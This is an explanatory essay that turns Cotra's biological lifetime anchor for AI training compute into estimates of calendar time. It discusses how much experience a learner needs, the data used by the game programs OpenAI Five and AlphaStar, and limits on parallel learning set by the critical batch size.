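# The lifetime anchor and calendar time: how far learning from experience can be sped up

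## What the lifetime anchor counts, and how compute turns into calendar time

The lifetime anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train an AI system with roughly human abilities. The idea is that a machine that learned about as well as a person should need about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing from a newborn's into a capable adult's. The usual figure for a human life up to the age of about 32 is 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, included the estimate in a 2020 draft report on when very powerful AI might arrive. It was one of six "biological anchors" in the report, and she gave it the least weight.

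The anchor specifies how much computation training uses but not how long training lasts. Depending on the hardware, 1e24 operations can take hours or decades. A system that learns by acting and observing the results also has to wait for those results, and faster chips do not shorten a clinical trial, for example. Getting a date from the anchor therefore requires working out how much experience the learner needs and how fast that experience can accumulate in wall-clock time (time as it passes in the world).

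### Learning from experience

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, usually called an agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. The rule by which it chooses its actions is its policy. One complete attempt at a task, from the start to a known outcome, is an episode. Commonly, a group of agents works through many episodes with a fixed policy, a training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely, and the agents start again with the new version. Each such cycle is a round. The agents have to produce their training data by acting, whereas language models get much of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people have already written.

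The best-known statement of the experience-driven route to advanced AI is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), an essay by David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that the useful human data in mathematics, coding and science are close to running out, and that a system that imitates people cannot discover what people do not know. They propose that an agent get most of its ability from data it generates by interacting with its environment, which improve as the agent does. They expect such agents to learn from long streams of experience instead of short exchanges, and to take their rewards from measured consequences, where today's systems often rely on a human rater's opinion. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind,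 which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

A proof checker gives its verdict quickly, and a laboratory can run as many copies of it as it has machines for. Silver and Sutton also propose rewards that arrive far more slowly, such as a pupil's exam results, a user's sleep over many months and the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Near the end of their essay, they acknowledge that a new drug still needs real trials, and that the wait for physical results may act as "a natural brake" on the pace at which AI improves itself. The essay sets out a research programme and doesn't estimate how much this wait would slow progress or how much experience the agents would need. For quantities, we have to return to the lifetime anchor.

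### From the brain to 1e24 FLOP, and from there to 1e28

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates that the brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second and that an intelligent person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 1e24 FLOP. The length of a life is the more certain number. The brain figure is roughly the median from a separate report by Joe Carlsmith, and no one has measured it directly. The brain has some 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Even a simple count of one operation per signal gives a range of two orders of magnitude, from 1e13 to 2e15 FLOP per second.

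Cotra did not think that a machine could match the brain's efficiency, so she raised the estimate by about three orders of magnitude, an adjustment she calls somewhat arbitrary. Her main evidence was the amount of data used to train existing systems. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on about 200 lifetimes of play, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar on about 10,000. She also drew on an informal comparison by Paul Christiano, in which manufacturing human artefacts took three to five orders of magnitude more energy than producing their natural counterparts. Babies may also be born with evolved knowledge of faces, objects or the structure of language, which a machine would need extra computation to acquire.

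The shift puts the median at 1e27 FLOP, but summaries of her report often give 1e28, which she reached in a later step. She reasoned that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's (1e23 FLOP) were enough for a transformative model, meaning one with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, some company would already have trained one. She therefore set the probability of anything below 1e23 FLOP to zero, scaled down the probabilities between 1e23 and 1e27, and left those above 1e27 unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved the median of the remainder up to about 1e28. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives both numbers but presents 1e27 as the result of the brain figures alone. Those figures give 1e24, and the thousandfold adjustment raises it to 1e27.

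Even after these corrections, Cotra gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5%. The argument about companies counts against it, since many could have paid for a run of 1e24 or 1e25 FLOP. She also saw only two ways it could be true, and thought both unlikely. A model much smaller than the brain, running on perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per second of experience, might suffice if it could learn from examples of a few seconds or less. Or researchers might find a way, within two to five years, for a brain-sized model to learn from far less data than known trends imply.

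The most direct reply is by Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, supposes for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, and that nobody has yet discovered it. In that case, companies could not have used the algorithm, so their failure to build a transformative model is not evidence against the anchor. The amount of data that GPT-3 and AlphaStar needed is not evidence against it either. He also objects that the comparison with manufactured goods counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's figure has already translated neurons into chip operations. He guesses that a good implementation would need much less than 1e24 FLOP, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers faster than it could simulate the circuits of a pocket calculator. He and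 Cotra thus disagree mostly about which algorithms will produce transformative AI. Her adjustment is the reasonable starting point for someone who expects methods like the present ones to do it.

### How far present training runs have come

The largest training runs passed 1e24 FLOP some time ago. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, and that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, reports a New York Times figure of nearly 1e27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The figure is second-hand but fits the trend. If it is right, the biggest run used close to a thousand times the raw anchor, about equal to Cotra's median before the cut. At fivefold growth a year, a run of 1e28 FLOP would follow within a year and a half.

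Her medians also refer to the algorithms of 2020, and she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Scott Alexander reviews the whole report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concludes that its premise held up, because progress since 2020 has come smoothly from computation, but that its headline date in the 2050s did not. Based on one study of image classifiers, Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make each FLOP go about 30% further every year. Later data from Epoch AI put the gain at about 200%, a factor of three. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. Alexander does not judge the lifetime anchor by name. He finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that a forecast built only on the middle one, a brain-sized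 model that plans over hours or days, gives almost the same date as one that uses them all.

A threefold yearly gain compounds to about 700 over six years. Taken literally, a run of 1e27 FLOP in 2026 is worth some 7e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, well past even the adjusted lifetime median. Yet world output is not growing at the 30% a year that Cotra associated with a transformative model. The anchor may have been too low, as she suspected, or the right algorithm may be missing, as Byrnes thinks. For some abilities, the scarce ingredient may now be the right sort of experience rather than compute. The comparison cannot show which explanation is correct, because much of the compute in these runs went into training on existing text, and the measured efficiency gains come largely from that kind of training.

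### The estimate is in subjective time

Cotra measures compute in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second. For a language model that is three or four words of text, so a model that reads 3,500 words in one second of wall-clock time goes through about a thousand subjective seconds. The lifetime anchor's 1e9 seconds are subjective seconds. A brain-sized learner would need 32 years to get through them on hardware that delivers 1e15 FLOP per second, and a little over a day on hardware ten thousand times faster.

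The compute figure does not even fix the amount of subjective time. Cotra makes no assumption about the size of the model here, so the thousandfold adjustment could go into a larger model, into more experience, or into some of each. If one divides the total by the cost of a subjective second, the same budget covers very different amounts of experience:

| FLOP per subjective second | Experience in 1e24 FLOP | Experience in 1e27 FLOP | Experience in 1e28 FLOP |
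|---|---|---|---|
| 1e12 (the small model Cotra thought the hypothesis would need) | 1,000 lifetimes | 1 million lifetimes | 10 million lifetimes |
| 1e15 (her figure for the brain) | 1 lifetime | 1,000 lifetimes | 10,000 lifetimes |
| 1e16 (her central guess for a transformative model) | 0.1 lifetimes | 100 lifetimes | 1,000 lifetimes |

AlphaStar lies beyond the top of the table. Its 1e23 FLOP covered about 400,000 years of play, or roughly 8e9 FLOP per subjective second. DeepMind could use that compute to have a small model play an enormous number of games because StarCraft is software. For a learner that must deal with patients or customers, the row matters more than the column.

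Cotra discusses calendar time in footnotes about another of her anchors, the "long horizon" one, which assumes a brain-sized network that learns from episodes lasting months or years of subjective time. If each episode takes several subjective years, she writes, running the model in real time with a lot of human interaction would probably take too long. Developers would have to run it faster than real time and rely on people for only a tiny proportion of the data. She puts the required speed at thousands of forward passes per second (a forward pass is one run of the input through the network), whereas she thinks 0.1 to 10 are enough to keep pace with a person. She imagines a model that spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a human overseer gives a verdict. This would take perhaps a few hours of wall-clock time, a speed-up of nearly 9,000 times.

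The theorem and the novel suit this because nothing outside the computer has to happen while the model works. Another of her suggestions saves compute but not always calendar time. She notes that in some tasks the agent needs to act only at the start and then wait for the result. This saves FLOP because the compute-heavy model is idle while the environment, which needs little compute, keeps running. If the environment is a simulator, this also saves calendar time. If it is a field of wheat or a company's market share, the developers save only electricity, because they still have to wait for the result.

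### Byrnes's 140 days

Byrnes made the first explicit attempt to turn the lifetime anchor into a training time. AlphaStar's run took 14 days and used 1e23 FLOP, so a run ten times as large, at 1e24 FLOP, should take 140 days on the same hardware. Thirty-two years of experience in 140 days comes to about 80 subjective seconds per wall-clock second. This matches the speed of AlphaStar's hardware, which delivered about 8e16 FLOP per second, as much as 80 brains would use at 1e15 each. More money, better chips or a more efficient algorithm would shorten the time further.

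Byrnes says the result holds only if the brain-like algorithm is at least as parallelizable as AlphaStar, meaning that many chips can share the work at least as well. This is a considerable assumption, because AlphaStar's agents played a great many games at once. Together they played 400,000 years of StarCraft in 14 days, or about ten million seconds of play per second of real time, but no single game ran at anything like that rate. Byrnes's learner lives one life, in order, 80 times faster than a person would, so many chips have to cooperate on a single train of thought. He takes seriously a comparison by AI Impacts, a research group, which implied that the supercomputers of 2015 could not move signals between processors fast enough to run a brain even in real time. He replies that most connections in the brain are short and would fall within one chip, which by his rough count cuts the traffic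 between chips about a thousandfold.

He also considers a learner that needs a body. If it could be trained only by controlling a robot for tens of thousands of hours, one after another, and copies could not share what they learned, training speed would be limited "even if we had infinitely fast computers". He thinks this is highly unlikely, because he expects videos, books and virtual environments to supply nearly all the experience. With one or two full-length runs and many small ones, he finds it plausible that training time adds less than five years to the arrival of human-level AI, where "plausible" means a probability above about 25%. This is a modest claim, and it rests mostly on the view that experience is easy to speed up.

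His hardware estimate now looks cautious. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of late 2025 could do that many runs in a month. Leading models since GPT-4 have each taken over 1e25 FLOP, according to the background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Together these figures imply more than 2e26 FLOP a month, enough to complete 1e24 FLOP in less than four hours and 1e27 in less than five months. However, Lee counts separate runs side by side, and one learner living one life could probably not use all of that capacity. Epoch AI calculates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, a trend that may end around 2027. Cotra's forecast left out the length of runs.

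### A formula for calendar time

Neither Cotra nor Byrnes gives a general rule for the conversion. For learning that proceeds in rounds, some simple bookkeeping is enough:

**T = R × (max(h/s, E/(R·N·s)) + d + u)**

- T is the wall-clock time that the whole training takes.
- E is the total experience the learner needs, in seconds of task time, summed over all copies.
- N is the number of copies that gather experience at once.
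- s is the speed-up, the number of seconds of task time that pass per wall-clock second. In the real world s is 1.
- R is the number of rounds, each of which has to wait for the one before.
- h is the length of one episode in task time.
- d is the feedback delay, the wait that the world imposes between an action and knowing its result.
- u is the time it takes to update the policy at the end of a round.

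In each round, a copy has to gather its share of the experience, which is E/(R·N) seconds of task time, and a speed-up of s divides that time by s. Each copy must also complete at least one episode, so the formula uses the longer of the share and the episode. The wait for results and the update come next, and a faster simulator shortens neither. A delay that occurs inside the simulator passes at the simulator's speed, so it counts toward h instead of d.

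Byrnes's case is the simplest. With one copy, a speed-up of 80, no delay and negligible updates, learning takes 1e9/80 seconds, or about 145 days, which matches his 140 days apart from rounding.

Suppose instead that a thousand copies share one lifetime of experience in real time, as a fleet of robots might. With a single round and no delays, each copy gathers a million seconds, so collecting 32 years of experience takes about 12 days. But all the copies follow the starting policy for the full 12 days, and none of them builds on what it or the others have found out. They would probably learn little, as would a child who behaved like a newborn for 32 years.

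If the same lifetime of experience has to be split into 100 rounds, and each round's results take 30 days to arrive, a thousand copies would each work for under three hours per round and then wait. The total would be about 3,010 days, or more than 8 years. A million copies would need only ten seconds of work per round, but the total would still be 3,000 days. Extra copies can, however, make up for a task needing more experience. If it needed a thousand lifetimes, as the adjusted anchor implies for a brain-sized model, a thousand copies would take 40 years, including the waits, and a million copies would take just over 8.

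Even without any delay, additional copies stop helping at N = E/(R·h), where each copy runs one episode per round. For one lifetime in 100 rounds with day-long episodes, that is about 116 copies. With more copies, training still takes 100 days in real time, and only a faster environment or fewer rounds will shorten it.

Compute enters the formula mainly through N·s. The number of copies, times their speed-up, times the FLOP each uses per subjective second, cannot exceed the FLOP per second the hardware delivers. The data centre in Lee's estimate could run more than 70,000 brain-sized learners in real time, or fewer at higher speed. Since compute at the level of the raw anchor is no longer scarce, the result depends mostly on the other quantities. E depends on how efficiently a system learns from each hour of experience, which differs enormously between current methods. R has a minimum that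 is hard to know in advance.

The formula also simplifies in two ways that can mislead. It treats E as independent of N, although a thousand copies with the same policy will often repeat one another's experience and so need more of it in total. It also assumes that each round starts only after the last result of the previous round arrives. In practice, a developer would keep the agents busy by running several batches of experience at once. This makes better use of the waiting time, but the agents would be acting before they had learned from the pending results.

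## Estimating how much experience a learner needs

There are three common ways to choose E, the total experience in the formula for calendar time. An estimator can use a single human lifetime, about 1e9 seconds, because a person needs no more than that. An estimator can also use the amount that existing training algorithms have used, which is hundreds or thousands of lifetimes. If training starts from a system that already knows a great deal, E can be the days or weeks such a system needs to learn a new job. The largest of these values is more than ten million times the smallest, so the choice can affect the estimated date more than any assumption about chips.

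### One human lifetime

Competent adults are evidence that 32 years of experience can be enough. Byrnes thinks it is far more than enough, because the cleverest 15-year-olds program better than most adults and did not spend every minute of those 15 years learning as efficiently as possible. The 32 years also include sleep. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 21 waking years by age 32, and only 10 by age 15.

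The figure applies to a machine only if the machine has similar sample efficiency, meaning it needs about as little experience as a person to reach a given skill. Byrnes assumes this, because his learner runs an algorithm like the brain's. If today's methods continue, one lifetime is better read as a lower bound on the experience a machine needs.

### What existing algorithms have used

The usual evidence for a larger E is Cotra's 2020 comparison of the data needs of AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and GPT-3 with a human lifetime of experience. All three systems are now outdated, and her numbers for the two game-playing programs differ considerably from their developers' published figures.

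Cotra put OpenAI Five's experience at 7,000 years of Dota 2. OpenAI itself reported about 45,000 years of play over ten calendar months, or some 1,400 lifetimes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) supports the larger number. It reports that the program trained for 180 days, learning from batches of about two million frames every two seconds. If a "frame" is one of the program's own decisions, which it made every 0.133 seconds of game time, this comes to about 66,000 years. If it is a frame of the game engine, which runs at 30 a second, the total is about 16,000 years, still more than Cotra's figure.

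Some of those years went into adapting to changes in the project. The game's publisher released new versions, and the developers changed the reward, the network and the parts of the game it could handle. Each time, they carried over the partly trained network instead of starting again. They later trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch on the finished set-up. Training took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and Rerun beat the original in over 98% of games. If its experience shrank in the same proportion, it played about 9,000 years, or some 270 lifetimes. About 1,400 lifetimes is therefore a reasonable estimate for a first attempt, and about 270 for repeating the training with a known set-up.

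For AlphaStar the correction goes the other way. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes training twelve agents side by side for 44 days. Each agent's training hardware processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each piece of data twice, and a step lasted 370 milliseconds of game time on average. That is roughly 1,100 years of play per agent and 13,000 for all twelve, or about 400 lifetimes. If all 50,000 steps were new, the total doubles. Cotra's 400,000 years is therefore at least 15 times too high for this version. bit-tech, a technology news site, quotes DeepMind as saying that each agent in an earlier, 14-day run had up to 200 years of play. Reaching her total would take 2,000 such agents.

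| System | Cotra's figure | Figure from the developers' numbers |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 400,000 years, about 10,000 lifetimes | 13,000 to 27,000 years, about 400 to 800 lifetimes |
| OpenAI Five | 7,000 years, about 200 lifetimes | 45,000 years, about 1,400 lifetimes |
| GPT-3 | 3,000 years of reading, about 100 lifetimes | 300 billion tokens, which gives the same result at three tokens a second |

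The GPT-3 figure depends on the assumed reading speed, since a token is a word or a piece of one. It is also based on someone who reads day and night for 32 years. GPT-3 saw about 1,200 times as much text as a person who reads for two hours a day over the same period.

The corrected totals for the two game programs are much closer, at several hundred to a little over a thousand lifetimes each. Professional players need a few years. The main reason to take E from these totals is that they were measured on real machines. They are probably inflated, though, because the projects could generate experience very easily.

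### Getting more out of each hour

OpenAI Five learned from each piece of play about once, then discarded it. In short runs at a smaller scale, Berner and colleagues found that using the same data two or three times made training about half as fast, and using it eight times could stop the program from becoming competent at all. With hundreds of thousands of processors producing new games, they had little reason to look for a method that needed less play.

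The Atari 100k test limits a program to 100,000 decisions in each of 26 old video games, or about two hours of play per game. In 2021, EfficientZero became the first program to score higher than a human tester on the median game, and later programs have improved on it. EfficientZero learns to predict how the game will respond and uses the predictions to plan, so it does far more computation for each hour of play. This makes sense when compute is plentiful and experience is scarce. However, Atari games have simple rules and frequent scores, so the two-hour figure doesn't show how long a program would need to learn a job.

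Recorded human experience can also replace much of what a learner would otherwise have to gather. Before AlphaStar played any games against itself, Vinyals and colleagues trained it to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games of StarCraft. At about ten minutes each, these amount to some 18 years of play, a little over half a lifetime. Imitation alone put the program above 84% of ranked human players, and the thousands of years of self-play then put it above 99.8%. Vinyals and colleagues found the human data critical, because a program that experiments at random is very unlikely to find a strategy that needs thousands of correct steps in a row.

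This suggests splitting E into recorded experience and experience the learner has to produce by acting. A learner can process recorded experience as fast as the hardware allows, so only the second part goes into the calendar-time formula. For AlphaStar, that part was still very large, and nearly all of it was used to improve from good to excellent.

### Cotra's argument that fast learning must itself be learned

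E would be tiny for a pretrained system that learned a new job in days. Cotra's report argues that such a system would be very expensive to create, because its ability to learn quickly would have to come from a great deal of earlier experience.

Cotra argues that a transformative model must either take over a wide range of jobs, which requires learning new skills at work about as efficiently as a person does, or speed up research, which requires mastering new fields with little human help. She notes that the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, makes a small adjustment to the network after each batch of data. It applies the same simple rule to every example, whereas a person can reason about what a particular experience implies. Its sample efficiency had not improved dramatically in decades of use, and she doubts that researchers could design by hand a rule that learns as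 efficiently as people do.

Her alternative is meta-learning, in which developers would use the slow method to find a network that has its own, faster way of learning. She thinks evolution did something similar when it shaped the brain's development, motivation and attention over hundreds of millions of generations. Telling which of two similar animals is the better learner requires observing both as they learn, and in evolution, each such comparison took about a generation. Cotra therefore expects that, by default, training for this ability will need feedback over months or years of subjective time.

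She calls this quantity the effective horizon length. It is the amount of subjective time that the learner has to live through to get one useful data point. In her model the total experience is

**E = H × K × P^α**

where H is the effective horizon length in seconds, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and K and α are constants that she estimated from the data needs of earlier systems. The term K × P^α is the number of data points. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many.

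Her worked example is a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She sets H at one hour, because people need a few hours to play a new game well, and assumes a network of about 3 billion parameters, somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain. This gives about 65 billion data points of an hour each, or about 230,000 lifetimes of play. Training would take 2e25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million in 2020. (Her printed formula has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but her total matches 3 billion parameters.) She thought the price explained why nobody had built such a model. A run of that size is now ordinary for a leading developer, so what would be hard to get is 65 billion hours of suitably varied games.

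For a transformative model, the same reasoning gives much larger totals. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years, in three bands. Dividing her median compute for each band by her central guess of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second implies about a million lifetimes for the short band (median horizon 32 seconds), about 3 billion for the middle band (nearly nine hours) and about 10 trillion for the long band (one year). Even for the short band, a million copies running in real time would need 32 years. These figures are rough because the medians are uncertain, but they show how much the calendar estimate depends on H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty.

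### Why the horizon may be shorter

She gives six reasons why developers might manage with shorter horizons. One, already mentioned, is that in some tasks the agent acts only at the beginning and then waits, which saves compute. The other five relate more directly to how much experience the learner needs.

A model can learn from human judgement instead of waiting for distant results, much as a child learns to brush its teeth from adults' praise rather than from a dentist's findings decades later. A person who knows which actions tend to turn out well can reward the model for them at once, or the model can imitate an expert. Both methods are limited by what the human knows, so they help most with jobs that people already do well.

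Long decisions may also break down into short steps. An owner who sells her company can usually explain the decision as a chain of smaller judgements about the offer, the number of users and the prospects for growth. Developers could train a model on such steps, let it combine many of them into a slow and careful answer, and then train it to give that answer directly. DeepMind trained its Go and chess programs in a similar way.

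Some skills might generalise from short problems to long ones. Cotra's example is arithmetic. A model that has worked through sums of increasing size will probably learn the actual rules, because they are the most natural way to get all the sums right, and those rules work for numbers of any length.

Long-horizon skills may be simple and need few examples. Cotra imagines a robot that must learn to control a complicated body and also find out that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Walking is hard to learn but gives quick feedback, while "keep going left" takes 10,000 steps to test but is very simple to store. If the robot needs a million one-step examples to walk and a hundred 10,000-step examples to choose a direction, the average horizon is about two steps. Cotra sees something like this in OpenAI Five, which played at a very high level with a horizon of about two minutes, largely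 because it was so good at fast combat. Results from Berner and colleagues partly support this. Their trained agent had a horizon of three minutes in games that last about 45 minutes. When they continued its training with horizons of six to twelve minutes, it won more often, but each extension helped less than the one before.

Finally, parts of many jobs have a short horizon. A venture capitalist assesses one company after another, and a lawyer or a doctor often has to understand a new problem and give advice within hours or days. A model that did only these parts well could be worth a lot, even if people still handled the long-term relationships.

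How much these reasons matter depends on how a learner's data divides between short and long skills. Cotra works out one simple case, in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if it is 20%. Nobody knows how to measure this share. Cotra at first thought long skills would account for most of the training computation, but ended very uncertain. She thinks differing intuitions on this point explain much of the disagreement about dates among the people she talked to.

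### How much practice is left for the real world

Byrnes reaches a much smaller E because he expects researchers, rather than a training run, to discover the fast learning algorithm. The learner would then get nearly all its experience from recordings and virtual environments, with a little practice on real objects at the end. As evidence, he cites the reverse case, in which people who have spent their lives in the real world learn to get around in a virtual one very quickly.

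The comparison supports him only in part. Designers build virtual worlds to resemble the real one, so a person who puts on a headset already knows nearly everything that matters there. A learner that has only watched videos has seen jars opened thousands of times but has never felt how hard to grip the lid. The estimator needs to know whether learning what the videos leave out takes an afternoon or several years.

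In a later post, *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes applies the same idea to single jobs. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot by trying it, improving rapidly within a few hours, without a research project first. He expects that one future AI design could do the same with robots, industrial design or anything else. E for a new task would then be about as much experience as a person needs, which is hours for an unfamiliar machine and a few years for a profession. This is the strongest argument for choosing a short period, but it depends on an algorithm that does not exist yet, and Byrnes does not think language models will develop into it.

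More pessimistic critics regard slow learning as a basic limit of current systems that more data and compute will not remove. They argue that for many skills the records do not exist. Nearly all psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, and few people film themselves operating an obscure piece of factory equipment. They also argue that a learner that needs hundreds of lifetimes of experience to adjust will always be out of date, because the world keeps changing, as when a rival adopts a new strategy or a regulator changes the rules.

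The game programs offer evidence on both sides of this last point. Vinyals and colleagues note that their test of AlphaStar, under anonymous accounts, did not directly measure whether opponents could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. OpenAI did run a public test of that kind, in which OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games over four days, counting those its opponents abandoned. Only 29 teams accounted for its 42 defeats, so some teams had found a way to beat it more than once. But the program adapted when the game's rules changed. OpenAI moved it to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match against the world champions, which it won. At its average rate of 250 years of play a day, it would have had about 2,000 years of play in which to adjust.

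So a slow learner can keep up with change if its developers can multiply its experience fast enough. They could do that with Dota 2 because the new version of the game was a program they could run thousands of times. They could not, in eight days, give a learner 2,000 years of practice applying a changed tax code for real clients. The pessimists' case is therefore strongest for tasks that involve people and weakest for software.

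It also applies more to some kinds of learning than to others. The large totals all come from training that changes a network's parameters. A language model can also pick up a task from instructions and a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Cotra noted this ability in GPT-3 in 2020, but saw it only in tasks that would take a person less than a minute. Language models have improved enormously since, so that limit is no longer very informative. Where this kind of learning is enough, E could be the few examples a new colleague would need. Otherwise, the model still needs the slow training that changes its parameters.

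### From lifetimes to years

The calendar time needed for a given E depends on how many copies can gather it. A thousand robots working in real time and sharing everything they learn would take 32 years to collect 1,000 lifetimes of experience. A million software copies at the same speed would take 12 days.

| Experience needed | 1,000 robots in real time | 1 million software copies in real time |
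|---|---|---|
| 1 lifetime | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 30 lifetimes | 1 year | 8 hours |
| 1,000 lifetimes | 32 years | 12 days |
| 10,000 lifetimes | 320 years | 4 months |

These are minimum times, since they leave out rounds, waiting and the experience that copies duplicate. They also assume the hardware is available, and a million brain-sized copies running in real time would need about 1e21 FLOP per second. The table still shows that a precise estimate of E matters more for robots than for software. An error of a factor of 30 changes the time for software from hours to days, but it can change the time for robots from one year to a working lifetime.

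That factor of 30 comes from the common mistake of reading the thousandfold adjustment to the lifetime anchor as a thousand lifetimes of experience, when part of the extra compute may go to a larger model. In Cotra's account, a model that uses ten times as much compute per subjective second also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes a hundred times as much compute. On that rule, a thousandfold increase in compute would allow a model about 30 times larger than the brain, trained on about 30 lifetimes of experience. A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect those 30 lifetimes in one year, but would need 32 years to collect a thousand.

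## Finding how much learning can happen at the same time

A million copies can collect a thousand lifetimes of experience in 12 days, but this speeds up learning only if what one copy learns adds to what the others learn. The order of the lessons also has to be flexible. If a learner needs one lesson to understand the next, a second copy cannot save time by starting on the next lesson early.

### Ten copies for an hour, or one copy for ten hours

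Byrnes's estimate of 140 days assumes a single learner that goes through one lifetime of experience in sequence. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, objected that the speed of one copy hardly matters because developers would run many copies. DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero learned within hours, although none of its games was especially fast.

Byrnes turned the objection into a thought experiment in which developers make ten copies of a model with roughly the abilities of an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a baking programme, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Byrnes asks whether the developers could then combine everything the copies learned into one model that is as good as one that did the ten things in sequence.

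Byrnes imagined that a machine-learning practitioner would say yes, since neural networks have always learned from many examples at once, and that a biologist would say no, because brains did not evolve to merge and nobody has a reason to expect that they could. People pool what they know by talking, but he doubted that this would much help a learner that already has all the human textbooks.

Gwern replied that the biologist's answer assumes what it should prove. Animals cannot split, merge or replay a stored experience exactly, so evolution could not have used parallel learning even if the brain's algorithm allowed it. The absence of parallel learning in animals is therefore no evidence about whether the algorithm allows it. Gwern also argued that any learner must estimate from noisy evidence which adjustments would help, and more evidence improves the estimate, just as someone about to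 enter a maze full of traps would want to watch as many people as possible go through first.

Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would help, but asked how much. Some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation, and both before the more abstract parts of algebra. He thought 30 years of experience might fit into fewer than 30 subjective years if the copies worked on sufficiently different subjects and merged often, but he could not say whether that meant 15, five or two. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* assumes that copies cannot share experience. Byrnes called this the worst case and added a note to the post about the alternative.

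Gwern is right about the biologist. But the evidence for the practitioner's answer comes from neural networks trained by gradient descent, and Byrnes assumes a learner that uses something else. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the brain learns quickly from one experience at a time, which gradient descent does badly. For a forecaster who expects present methods to continue, the disagreement depends on how much data one update can use and how many updates have to wait for earlier ones, both of which researchers can study.

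### How much data one update can use

In gradient descent, a training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's errors. These numbers make up the gradient, which the program estimates from a batch of examples and uses to set the direction of the next update. An estimate from a very small batch is mostly noise, so using ten times as many examples makes the update far better. Once a batch is so large that another of the same size would give almost the same gradient, doubling it barely improves the update.

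McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where the change happens. They compare the variance of the gradient from one example to the next with the squared size of the average gradient. The ratio predicts the critical batch size, B*. For a batch of B examples, their model gives

**steps = S_min × (1 + B\*/B)**

**data = D_min × (1 + B/B\*)**

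A step is one update to the network. S_min is the number of steps training would need with unlimited batch sizes, and D_min is the least data it would need with very small batches. The critical batch size, B*, is D_min divided by S_min. Training at B* takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data.

Suppose a learner needs at least 10,000 updates and at least 10 million episodes, so B* is 1,000 episodes. Each copy plays one ten-minute episode in real time before every update, and the update takes no time.

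| Copies, each playing one episode per update | Updates | Total episodes | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million | 764 days |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million | 139 days |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million | 76 days |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1 billion | 70 days |

The first tenfold increase in copies saves 625 days, the second saves 63, and the third saves 6. Well beyond the critical batch size, the total experience E grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. The calendar-time formula leaves out this growth.

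McCandlish and colleagues tested the model on tasks from recognising handwritten digits to playing Dota 2. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small network that compresses photographs of house numbers to over 10 million observations for the full five-against-five version of Dota 2. They could not do the runs needed to measure the Dota figure properly, so it is a lower bound based on the batch size OpenAI's team was using. Their ratio predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. The critical batch size was larger for harder tasks, and it typically grew tenfold or more during a single training run.

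This supports Gwern's view that a system learning many difficult things at once could make use of an enormous number of copies. But B* is a ratio, and it can be large because the task needs a lot of data. A high critical batch size lets a developer collect that data by running more copies instead of running for more years. It does not reduce S_min, and with enough copies the calendar time depends on S_min alone.

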